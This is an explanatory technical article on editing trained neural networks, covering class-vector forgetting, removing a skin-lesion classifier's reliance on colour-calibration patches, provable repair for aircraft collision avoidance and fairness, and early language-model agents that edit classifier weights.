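The vector κ(c) summarises what the network learned about that class during fine-tuning, and adding or subtracting multiples of it strengthens or weakens what was learned. Subtracting it once returns the class's average features to their values before fine-tuning. To make a network forget a class, Kim and Do subtract 1.5 times the vector.

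Subtracting the Class Vector of, for example, ordinary buses from that of snowy buses gives roughly the average effect of snow on the features of a bus. In an invented example, ordinary buses have average features (3, 0) and snowy buses (2, 2), so the effect of snow is (−1, 2). A new picture of a snowy bus has features (2.2, 1.7). Subtracting the effect of snow gives (3.2, −0.3), which is close to the average for ordinary buses.

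They apply the shift in one of two ways. The gated version leaves the weights alone and works on each new image as it arrives:

1. Compute the image's features.
2. Measure how closely they point in the same direction as the average features of the target class (their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones).
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.5, add the shift. Otherwise leave the features as they are.
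4. Pass the result to the last layer.

This requires no training, but the gate has to stay in place as long as the classifier is in use. The second version builds the shift into the weights by training a small part of the network until images of the target class produce the shifted features without the gate. When the goal is to forget a class, that part has only about 1,500 weights and trains in a few seconds.

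### Results on snow and misleading text

Kim and Do tested the method on three versions of CLIP's vision transformer, using the snow photographs that Santurkar and colleagues collected. The competing method in the last row trains the network to match each snowy image to the ordinary images of its class.

| Accuracy on snow photographs | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55.2% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
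| Gated shift | 69.7% | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| Shift built into the weights | 72.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% |
| Matching image by image | 72.0% | 73.9% | 74.6% |

The edited networks do much better than the unedited ones, but they beat the rival method by at most 4 points. Kim and Do had only about 100 images left for testing after setting aside a few per class for the edit, so that lead amounts to four photographs or fewer. They attribute the rival method to Santurkar and colleagues, but the version they describe lacks the rank-one restriction that mattered so much in the 2021 tests.

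The two snow edits also generalise differently. The police-van edit corrected errors on scooters and school buses without using pictures of either. A Class Vector edit needs a few snowy pictures of each class it is meant to help, and it was tested only on other pictures of those classes. In return, it should leave predictions for skis and snowmobiles unchanged. The gate makes this plausible, but the snow results cover only the seven classes the edits were meant to help.

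The results for misleading text look even better. With "iPod" written on six household objects, the three networks classified 48.9%, 76.7% and 38.9% of the pictures correctly. Building the shift into the weights raised this to 98.9%, 99.0% and 93.3%. However, the 90 or so pictures are mostly rotated, cropped and recoloured versions of a few originals, so the edit and test pictures can be nearly the same. Simple retraining on the same few pictures did better on the third network, at 98.8%.

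### Can one class change without the others?

Kim and Do claim that Class Vectors are independent, meaning that editing one class has almost no effect on the others. Their forgetting experiments are the best test of this, because they also measured accuracy on the other classes. The results for the gated version on ViT-B/16 mostly support the claim. For handwritten digits, satellite images and traffic signs, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell by at most 0.6 points. For aerial scenes, the network still correctly classified 28.2% of the images it was supposed to forget, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 2.2 points. For textures, the figures were 13.5% and 4.2 points.

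The version built into the weights did worse on ViT-B/32. Each figure below averages five edits, each of which made the network forget a different class.

| Task | Forgotten class, before | Forgotten class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Satellite images | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.5% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
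| Aerial scenes | 98.9% | 7.1% | 96.1% | 65.4% |
| Textures | 70.5% | 15.0% | 79.6% | 66.3% |

The aerial scenes come in 45 classes of equal size. With 100 test images per class, forgetting one class would remove about 92 correct predictions as intended and about 1,350 others by accident, nearly 15 times as many. The damage varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. These edits still did less harm than random shifts of the same size, which left accuracy on the other classes at 43.3%, so the Class Vector points in a meaningful direction.

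The claim of independence rests partly on a theorem. If fine-tuning spreads the classes' average features evenly around a common centre, and a few other conditions hold, then the Class Vector of one class is nearly at right angles to the average features of every other class. More exactly, once the common centre is subtracted, the cosine similarity between two classes is

−1 ÷ (number of classes − 1)

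With 45 classes this is −0.02, which is close enough to zero. With 10 classes it is −0.11. With two classes it is −1, so pushing features away from one class pushes them directly towards the other. The theorem therefore doesn't help with editing a yes-or-no classifier, such as one that detects a disease.

For the aerial scenes on ViT-B/32, Kim and Do measured an average similarity of −0.02, as the theory predicts, yet the other classes lost 31 points. This is probably because the theorem describes the directions of the features before the edit, while the damage comes from the training that builds the shift into the weights. That training uses only images of the target class. It moves their features to the right place but does not penalise changes to the features of other classes, which pass through the same weights. In the rank-one edit, the matrix C provides that penalty. An obvious repair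 would be to add some images from the other classes and penalise changes to their features, though this would need more data.

The gate protects other classes more directly, but not perfectly. When Kim and Do used it to make a ResNet-50 forget one handwritten digit, accuracy on the other nine was 84.2%, compared with 99.1% for the version built into the weights. On newsgroup posts, accuracy on the other topics was 57.9% with the gate, about 10 points lower than after a random shift. Kim and Do also report that edits stay independent when the threshold drops from 0.5 to zero, but a threshold of zero still excludes every image whose similarity is negative, so this doesn't show what would happen without a gate.

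Kim and Do describe the weight-based version as robust to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In their test on traffic signs, accuracy on the other classes stayed above 96% at four of the five rates they tried but fell to 60.3% at the highest. Accuracy on the forgotten class was zero at every rate, so checking only that class would not have revealed the drop.

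## Stopping a skin-lesion classifier from using coloured patches

A rank-one edit can also undo a shortcut that a classifier learned in training. One well-known shortcut is the coloured patches, used for colour calibration, that appear in some photographs in the ISIC Archive, a public collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches beside 46% of 19,298 benign lesions and none of 2,506 malignant ones. According to *S²COPE* (2026), a paper on finding visual concepts automatically, the patches come from one collection of benign lesions in the archive. They have no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, but a classifier can use them to identify almost half of the benign lesions.

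### What a patch can do to a diagnosis

The archive's test images don't include a malignant lesion beside a patch either, so an ordinary test can't reveal the danger. Nauta and colleagues therefore trained a standard network and pasted patches beside 361 malignant lesions, without covering the lesions. The network recognised 88.6% of these cancers without the patches and 19.1% with them. If a clinic used such a classifier and placed a calibration patch beside every lesion, most patients with skin cancer would get a "benign" result, which could delay their treatment.

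Nauta and colleagues also replaced the patches beside benign lesions with artificial skin. The share of these lesions that the network correctly called benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. For benign lesions that had never had a patch, the share was only 53.7%. The patch therefore accounts for about 21 points of the 46-point difference between the two groups. The rest probably arises because the patched lesions are easier to recognise as benign even without the patch, as the researchers suspect.

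Removing the patches from the training data didn't fully solve the problem. Nauta and colleagues retrained the network with artificial skin in place of every patch, but pasting patches beside malignant lesions still lowered the share it recognised from 83.9% to 51.2%. One possible reason is that the retraining images contained no patches, so the network had not learned to ignore them. *S²COPE* reports a similar result for a different classifier. Pasting in a patch made that classifier miss 74.9% of the cancers it had otherwise recognised. Deleting 6,463 training images that seemed to contain patches, then refitting the final linear classifier, lowered this to 59.9%. The filter used to find those images had missed about a sixth of the patched ones.

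In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) kept the patched images in the training set but penalised the network whenever a patch influenced its output. On test images without patches, this raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cancers and false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched images out of training instead raised it to 0.59.

### Choosing which layer to edit

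Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, edit the trained network instead. Their method works like this:

1. Take a photograph of a benign lesion with a patch, and make a clean copy by covering the patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture.
2. Blend the patched picture gradually into the clean one, and calculate how much each feature in each layer contributes to the change in the classifier's score.
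3. Weight these contributions towards what a rank-one edit can change, and pick the layer where the weighted contributions are largest overall.
4. Edit that layer so that the patched picture produces the values that the clean one did.
5. Measure the loss in accuracy. Keep the edit if the loss is within a set budget. Otherwise discard it and stop.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the scores for the two pictures nearly match.

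For the skin images, they used ten pairs of pictures and allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points in accuracy.

In step 2, the contribution of a feature is

(its value in the clean picture − its value in the patched picture) × its average gradient during the blending

where the gradient is how fast the score changes as the feature changes. The contributions in any layer add up to the whole change in score, so their total can't show which layer to edit. Suppose covering a patch lowers the score for "benign" by 0.3. One layer might have two contributions of −0.15, and another might have −0.8 and +0.5. Both total −0.3, but the second layer's contributions are much larger (0.94 against 0.21, taking the square root of the sum of squares). If the weighting in step 3 is the same for both, the method edits the second layer.

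Yang and colleagues checked the method's choice of layer by editing each layer separately in 12 networks. The method's first choice was the best layer in four of five ResNet-18 networks, four of five ResNet-34 networks and one of two EfficientNet-B4 networks. Each network had between 8 and 16 layers to choose from, so this is far better than chance. But they used EfficientNet-B4 for the skin images, and two networks are too few to show how well the method works on that design.

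Several small losses could also add up to more than the budget in step 5, because the published pseudocode compares each edited network with the one from the previous round. Comparing every version with the original network would prevent this.

### Is a learned shortcut easier to undo?

Yang and colleagues argue that undoing a learned shortcut is easier than adapting a network to new surroundings, such as snowy roads. One reason they give involves the matrix C, which summarises a layer's existing keys and helps keep the edit from disturbing them. A key from unfamiliar surroundings may have a component that no combination of existing keys can produce, and C contains no information about that component. But the network saw coloured patches in training, so C already includes their keys.

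This is true by definition, since the proof puts the patch's key into the set that C summarises. An editor could add a key for a snowy road to C in the same way. The distinction may not arise, because the edit uses the inverse of C, and C has an exact inverse only if combinations of the existing keys can produce every possible key. Including a key also doesn't prevent side effects, as in the earlier example of the bare road and the ski slope.

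They also argue that describing new surroundings takes many examples, but a network trained on both clean and patched pictures already responds to them accurately, so a single pair can be enough. The proof assumes that the training data contain such pairs, that training directly rewards the right keys, and that the training error approaches zero. It has little bearing on this case because an ordinary skin classifier learns only from diagnoses, and the archive's patched photographs don't come with clean copies.

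The intuition is still plausible, because the network already has a response to skin without a patch and the edit only has to produce that response when a patch is present. But Santurkar and colleagues' snow edit reused the network's response to an ordinary road in much the same way. Copying an existing response also limits the edit, because the classifier can't be expected to do better on a patched lesion than on the same lesion without the patch.

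### What the edit did to the skin classifier

The results for the skin images were:

| Method | Pairs or clean examples used | Overall accuracy | Without patches | With patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | – | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC (below) | 20 | 79.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 |
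| Rank-one edit, last layer only | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| Rank-one edit, layer chosen each round | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

The full method reduced the classifier's unearned accuracy advantage on images with patches from 26 points to 1.5. Accuracy on images without patches barely changed.

All the naturally patched lesions are benign, so the fall from 87.5% to 62.5% means more false alarms. The edit is meant to help the classifier miss fewer cancers beside patches, but none of these columns measures that. Before using the edited classifier, a clinic should paste patches beside malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, and count how many of those lesions the classifier misses.

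A gap near zero may also be the wrong goal. If the two columns describe different lesions and the patched ones are easier to classify, as in Nauta and colleagues' test, a classifier that ignored patches would still do better on them. In that case, closing the gap completely would mean the edit had also removed some real evidence.

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests about 200 images in each test set. If so, the full method's lead over editing only the last layer is about six images. Its advantage over fine-tuning with 20 examples is more convincing, because fine-tuning lowered accuracy on images without patches by 8.5 points. But Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only the last convolutional layer, so the comparison doesn't show how well fine-tuning the whole network would work.

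Yang and colleagues' results on Waterbirds are another reason for caution. Editing with ten examples raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2%, far below what Kirichenko and colleagues achieved by refitting the last layer of a different network. Yang and colleagues' version of group DRO reached only 63.6%, far below the method's earlier results. Their comparisons may therefore understate what rival methods can do.

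Yang and colleagues also tested planted triggers, where an attacker adds a logo to some training images and changes their labels so that the classifier predicts a chosen class when it sees the logo. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an edit with one example reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 1.3% with almost no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning on 20 examples reduced the success rate to 13.2%.

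### Removing the artefact's direction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) had earlier proposed two ways to correct such shortcuts. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) Both start by training a linear classifier to separate the features of images with an artefact, such as a patch, from those of images without it. The classifier's weights give the artefact's direction, v.

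A-ClArC, the augmentative method, adds the artefact to the features of images from other classes and continues training the later layers. The artefact then no longer indicates a particular class. P-ClArC, the projective method, needs no further training of the network. It moves every image to the same position along v:

x′ = x − v × (v·(x − z))

where x is the image's features, z is the average for images without the artefact, and v has length 1. This is the same kind of projection that Ravfogel and colleagues used to remove gender, except that it sets the unwanted component to its average in clean images instead of to zero.

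Yang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 after adding a logo to half of one class's training images:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Affected class, no logo | Affected class, with logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| P-ClArC, 20 examples | 88.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| A-ClArC, 20 examples | 92.4% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Rank-one edit, 1 example | 92.9% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
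| Rank-one edit, 20 examples | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

After P-ClArC, the classifier gets five in six images of the affected class wrong, even though the gap between the last two columns looks excellent. Overall accuracy falls by less than 6 points because that class is only one of ten.

P-ClArC works as intended only if everything else the network represents lies at right angles to v. In an invented example, a classifier adds two features, one for the patch and one for evidence that the lesion is benign, and predicts "benign" if the total is above zero. A clean benign lesion has features (0, 2), and the average clean image has (0, 0). If v is exactly the patch direction, (1, 0), the projection doesn't change this lesion's features. If v is instead (0.8, 0.6), the features become (−0.96, 1.28) and the total drops from 2 to 0.32. Something similar may have happened on CIFAR-10, where the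 logo appeared in only one class. A linear classifier trained to find the logo could easily have learned to find the class as well.

### Correcting only when the artefact is present

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found this kind of overlap in a skin classifier. Its direction for light reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches of skin, which may matter for the diagnosis. Their remedy, R-ClArC, first lets the classifier process the image as usual. It then applies the projection to the features and recalculates the prediction only if the classifier predicted a class associated with the artefact, a detector found the artefact, or both.

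They tested it on ISIC 2019, which covers several diagnoses and where the artefacts were plasters, skin markings and reflections. They made a second test set by adding a reflection to every image. The conditional version below requires both the class and the artefact.

| Network | Clean images: original | Always corrected | Conditional | Added reflections: original | Always corrected | Conditional |
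|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

Correcting every image lowered accuracy on clean images by between 16 and 34 points, while the conditional version lowered it by less than one. This largely answers the objection that correction harms clean images, but the conditional version helped little on images with reflections. On ResNet-18, accuracy on these images barely rose. On VGG16, the conditional version recovered 7 points, compared with nearly 37 when every image was corrected, partly because the conditions sometimes failed to trigger a needed correction. Using the predicted class as the only condition worked better on ResNet-18, raising accuracy on images with reflections to 59.5% without lowering it on clean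 images.

For coloured patches, the condition "predicted benign, with a patch" describes the case that endangers a patient. A bright patch is probably easier to detect than a reflection, but whenever the detector misses one, the original error remains. Even when the detector works, the projection may remove evidence about the lesion along with the patch. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the condition does not reduce it for images that contain a patch.

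Later work tries to make the correction more precise. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tests artefact directions made orthogonal to those of other concepts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes SpuFix, which stops a spurious direction from contributing positively to a class but leaves negative contributions unchanged. This would stop a patch from counting towards "benign" without forcing every image to the same position along the patch's direction.

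In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several corrections, including P-ClArC, on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent, but it adds altered copies of images to the training data, so it needs more training than a projection does. They also found that choosing a method's settings becomes unreliable when few validation images break the misleading pattern. The ISIC patches are an extreme case because no malignant image contains one, so an editor has to create images of malignant lesions with patches or photograph new ones.

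*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists other spurious features in skin images, including rulers, ink marks, hair and red skin. Rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions, so a classifier that no longer treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion may still treat the absence of a ruler that way.

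## Repairs proved to fix the listed errors

A rank-one edit may fail to correct even the photograph used to make it, so the editor has to test the result. In provable repair, the editor lists inputs and the output each must have, and an algorithm either finds new weights that satisfy the whole list or reports failure. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to do this by changing the weights of any single layer as little as possible.

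### The smallest change to a last layer

In an invented example, an image has features (1, 2), and its correct class trails the winning class by 1. The editor wants the correct class to lead by 0.1. Only the difference between the two classes' weights matters here, so let δ be the change in that difference. The requirement is

δ · (1, 2) = δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 1.1

Many values of δ satisfy this. The one with the smallest total absolute change is (0, 0.55), because changing the second weight has twice the effect of changing the first. An editor could instead minimise the largest change to any one weight, which gives about (0.37, 0.37).

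| What the editor minimises | Shift for the listed image (1, 2) | Shift for an image with features (3, 0) | Shift for an image with features (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 1.1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Largest single change | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.47 |

Both edits are guaranteed to correct the listed image, but not the other two images. If the image with features (0, 4) belongs to the class that used to win, and that class led by less than 2.2, the first edit makes the classifier mislabel it.

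Each further image on the list adds more inequalities of the same kind. The result is a linear program. It is similar to the problem solved to find Kanamori's least-change edits to decision trees, but it has no whole-number unknowns, so solvers can handle much larger cases.

### Why deeper layers are harder

In a hidden layer, each unit typically passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that for some image a unit outputs the larger of 0 and 2w − 3, where w is a weight. The output is 0 when w is 1 or 1.5, and 1 when w is 2. A weight therefore controls both whether the output is above zero and how large it is, so the final scores no longer change in proportion to the weight.

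Solving this exactly may require checking every combination of units being on or off, and 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The problem is NP-hard even for one layer, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method repaired only three points in a small aircraft network after running for a few days.

They avoid the problem by using two copies of the network. The first copy never changes, and its only job is to determine which units are on for each image. The second copy computes the scores using those on-off settings instead of its own, and the editor changes one layer of this copy. In the example, if w starts at 2, the unit stays on and outputs 2w − 3 whatever happens to w, even if the result is negative. For each image,

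new scores = old scores + J × Δ

where Δ is the list of weight changes and J records how fast each score changes with each weight. This equation is exact, so the repair is again a linear program.

One drawback is that the repaired classifier needs both copies, so it is no longer an ordinary network. The repair also can't switch on a unit that was off for an image, which rules out some repairs that an ordinary network would allow. Finally, the change is the smallest only among changes to the layer the editor picked, and, as with edits to decision trees, it may not be the one that alters the fewest predictions.

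### A list of hard photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, a small image network that they cut down to nine classes. The network correctly classified 93.6% of about 500 ordinary photographs, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that image classifiers often misclassify. They repaired it on photograph lists of different lengths and measured drawdown, the loss of accuracy on the ordinary photographs. Both methods below corrected every listed photograph. The fine-tuning results use whichever of two settings had the lower drawdown, or the second setting where they tied.

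| Photographs listed | Drawdown, provable repair | Time | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1 min 39 s | 8.2 points | 9 min 24 s |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2 min 51 s | 9.6 | 26 min 35 s |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4 min 45 s | 11.1 | 1 h 9 min |
| 752 | 5.3 | 8 min 28 s | 13.4 | 2 h 33 min |

With the full list, the repair fixed about 612 errors, but the error rate on ordinary photographs rose from 6.4% to 11.7%. The drawdown figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer had the lowest drawdown on those same photographs. For the full list, the solver found a repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that none existed in two others, and ran out of time on the last.

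The listed photographs had no common feature, so Sotoudeh and Thakur couldn't test whether the repair helped with similar ones. A repair that helps only with the listed photographs is no better than memorising them.

### Comparison with a lookup table

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, made this comparison directly by including a lookup table among their baselines. A lookup table is the strictest form of memory-based editing, since it overrides the network only when a listed image appears. Their method keeps the original network and needs no second copy. For each listed image, it adds constraints that hold units on or off, such as 2w − 3 ≥ 0 in the example above. With the units fixed, the scores are linear in one layer's weights and the constants in that layer and all later ones. The extra constraints rule out some repairs,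 but any solution is an ordinary network of the same size.

They listed 100 handwritten digits obscured by fog and tested the repaired networks on 9,000 other foggy digits and 10,000 clear ones. All four methods corrected the whole list. On the smallest network, the results were:

| Method | Drawdown on clear digits | Gain on other foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues' repair | 1.3 points | 31.5 points | 5 s |
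| Two-copy repair | 2.1 | 23.3 | 187 s |
| Local patches | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 s |

Local patches are small added networks that change the output only near a listed input. In *Neural network editing*, Fu (2024) argues for them because altering a network's weights can change its behaviour everywhere. But on the foggy digits, the patches did no better than a lookup table and took far longer to build. The results also suggest that generalisation and drawdown are hard to separate, since both come from changing the network's response to unlisted inputs.

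On larger networks, the balance between new mistakes and extra corrections varied widely. Tao and colleagues repaired ResNet152, which has 60 million weights, on 50 foggy photographs in about 44 minutes. The repaired network got all 50 right. On 200 versions of those photographs with lighter or heavier fog, the repair raised the number it got right by 38. Accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 ordinary test images fell by 1.32 points, or about 660 extra mistakes. The same kind of repair on VGG19 added only about 10 mistakes and raised the number right among the 200 foggy versions by 46.

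Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, again edit the last layer, but change only the weights of classes on the list. For one list of 700 images, this reduced the solving time from nearly eight hours to under five minutes. They then repaired a vision transformer on 10,000 weather-damaged images from 20 classes in 52 minutes. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.02 percentage points, or about 10 more mistakes, and accuracy on other weather-damaged images from those classes rose by 31.7 points.

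The 10,000 images were variations on only 100 photographs, which makes the gain on new photographs more impressive. But the result doesn't hold for every kind of network. With 2,000 listed images from four classes, drawdown was 0.01 points on the same transformer and 11.3 points on ResNet152. Nawas and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

### From points to regions

A list of foggy pictures can't include every density of fog, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also repair regions, which contain infinitely many inputs. One of their regions is the line between a clear picture of a digit and its foggy copy, where each point is a blend of the two.

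As an image moves along this line, the network's scores change in straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. If the correct class scores highest at both ends of a segment, it scores highest everywhere in between, so the algorithm only has to repair the ends. The ends stay in the same places during the repair because the first copy of the network doesn't change. The algorithm lists each shared end twice, once for each segment, because the segments may no longer meet after the edit.

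For 100 such lines, the algorithm had to meet the requirements at 16,024 points. The network initially recognised 96.5% of clear digits and 19.5% of foggy test digits.

| Method | Drawdown on clear digits | Accuracy on foggy test digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region repair, second layer | 2.4 points | 62.4% | 10 min 56 s |
| Region repair, last layer | 5.9 | 65.5% | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, better setting | 3.2 | 79.5% | 1.6 s |
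| Fine-tuning, worse setting | 31.4 | 57.2% | 3.1 s |

Sotoudeh and Thakur say fine-tuning sometimes generalises slightly better, which understates a lead of at least 14 points. But its results depended heavily on its settings, and it offers no guarantee for the blends between its training images. Fine-tuning and then testing the result is probably the right choice for someone who mainly wants to read foggy digits, but not for someone who needs certainty about particular inputs.

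### Aircraft collision avoidance

Certainty matters more for ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. The network in these experiments takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and chooses one of five advisories. Earlier work showed that it violates a safety property, a rule about which advisories are allowed in a given range of situations.

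In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the network's linear pieces only on two-dimensional slices of this five-dimensional space. They repaired ten slices in 21 seconds. The repair fixed 5,176 of 5,466 unsafe test points outside those slices and broke none of 5,466 safe ones. Fine-tuning fixed slightly more unsafe points (5,250) but broke 650 safe ones, and after 78 minutes it still got some of its training points wrong.

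Tao and colleagues' method can repair five-dimensional regions because it holds the earlier layers to a single linear piece across each region, so it needs to check only the corners. They first repaired 24 small boxes, which took 56 seconds. Outside the boxes, all 169,625 unsafe test points became safe, but 0.60% of the almost 284 million safe test points, or about 1.7 million, became unsafe. In these tests, the repair therefore introduced about ten times as many violations outside the boxes as it removed.

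They then divided the whole valid input space for five safety properties into 27,600 pieces and repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds. No valid input can now violate those properties, even as a side effect of the repair. This is a much stronger result than a proof that covers only listed errors. It doesn't show that the advice is still good in other respects, because the network can choose a worse advisory wherever a property allows several.

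### PROF: the same decision whatever the person's gender

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) applies region repair to fairness with a method called PROF. The editor lists some people, and PROF guarantees that changing only a listed person's gender, race or age never changes the decision. It doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct, that groups have equal error rates, or that the classifier ignores stand-ins for race, such as postcodes.

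PROF has two stages:

1. For each listed person, calculate a lower and an upper limit for every feature across all versions of that person. Then adjust the layers before the last one to narrow these ranges, while preserving accuracy on a small set of training records.
2. Find the smallest change to the last layer that puts each person's whole range of possible scores on one side of the threshold.

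Either side will do in stage 2, so the problem needs a yes-or-no variable for each person, which makes it a mixed-integer linear program.

Treating the ranges as independent would make the edits needlessly large. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the score is 1 − 0.1 × (feature 1 + feature 2), and each feature can reach 14. The score would be −1.8 if both reached 14 at once, but they can't, because one requires a high value of a certain input and the other requires a low value of the same input. The true minimum is −0.6. Guarding against −1.8 requires changing the weights by 0.129 in total. PROF uses limits that account for how the features depend on the inputs, which reduces the change to 0.098.

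Ma and colleagues tested PROF on small networks that predict income, credit risk, reoffending and responses to bank marketing. They listed 100 people for each repair. The table gives averages over nine combinations of dataset and attribute. "Inconsistent" means that changing the attribute can change the decision.

| Method | Inconsistent, listed people | Inconsistent, whole dataset | Accuracy lost | Time |
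|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9.2% | about 10% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning with the attribute flipped | 3.6% | 4.1% | 1.8 points | about 1 s |
| GRFT, the strongest rival | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.3 | about 1 s |
| PROF | 0% | 0.4% | 2.3 | 18 s |

PROF generalises impressively from a list of 100 people, but whether the repair is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common inconsistent decisions were beforehand. For age in the reoffending data, it reduced the share of people with inconsistent decisions from 44.9% to 0.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. For gender in the income data, it reduced that share only from 2.7% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

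The comparison leaves out a simpler edit, which is to give the classifier the same gender value for everyone. This would make every decision independent of the gender entry, for both listed and unlisted people, without a solver. It might reduce accuracy more, but it is an obvious thing to try first.

PROF has a clearer advantage under a looser definition of similarity that Ma and colleagues also tested. Two people might count as alike, for example, if their weekly working hours differ by at most one, whatever their gender. Fixing the gender entry wouldn't be enough under this definition. PROF again removed every inconsistency for the listed people, and reduced their average share in the whole dataset from 6.7% to 0.5%.

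### How much confidence a proof deserves

A bank that hears its classifier is "provably fair" may not realise that the proof covers only 100 applicants. Ma and colleagues also ran four tools that search for inconsistent decisions instead of sampling at random. On average, the tools found 5% to 16% as many such decisions in the repaired networks as in the originals. But one tool still found 74% as many in the income network repaired for race.

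Proving a repair correct over regions large enough to cover every input that matters works for ACAS Xu, where five numbers describe every situation and engineers can state what counts as unsafe. It is much harder for photographs, because nobody can write down the set of pixel values that make up "a bus on a snowy road". For example, a proof over the line between a clear digit and its foggy copy covers only blends of those two pictures, not fog in general.

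Computing power is another constraint. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the classic exact methods for checking a network over a region of inputs work only for small to medium-sized models. Newer editing methods use approximate bounds that are still safe to rely on. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) calculate bounds on a network's output that depend on the new weights, so a solver can choose weights that keep the output within the required range. They used this method to make image and text classifiers robust to small changes around particular inputs.

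*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a later paper by the same authors, presents a method that constrains how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, and applies it to image classifiers and language models. In principle, such a constraint could limit a skin-lesion classifier's response to a coloured patch, which is closer to correcting a decision rule than to correcting a list of predictions.

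All these guarantees also depend on the editor specifying the right outputs. If a hospital took those outputs from its pneumonia records, a successful repair would guarantee a "low risk" prediction for the asthmatic patients who had survived because of intensive care.

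## Language-model agents that edit classifier weights

A general-purpose language model can now work out a classifier's new weights in place of a purpose-built repair algorithm. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) named this practice weight-space programming. The language model inspects a network's weights and activations, reasons about what they compute, and writes new weights directly, without gradient training. If it has the tools, it also runs the edited network to test the change.

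The best-known results from language-model agents that edit weights come from networks other than classifiers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a network that drives a simulated car. Before the edit, the car failed to jump a ramp in all 256 attempts; afterwards, it succeeded in all 1,024. Astra also changed 0.016% of the weights in a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considers both measurements solid but points out that each comes from a single edit. In another run on the language model, with half as many tests allowed, accuracy reached only 14.1%.

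### Three kinds of request

Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, tested such agents on image classifiers and counted the side effects. They gave each agent one of three requests:

- Move a concept to another class, for example by making the network label one species of water bird as a land bird.
- Fix a confusion, where the network labels images of one class as another.
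- Fix a subgroup, such as sketches of one class that the network gets wrong.

Each request came with five or eight example images, labelled with the class they should receive, and 64 reference images whose predictions should stay the same. The agent never saw the images, only how the network responded to them. It could run the network on them 20 times, read weights 30 times (up to 512 numbers each time) and make eight edits of up to 65,536 weights each. It couldn't use gradients or add layers. The read limit kept it from copying the network and retraining it elsewhere.

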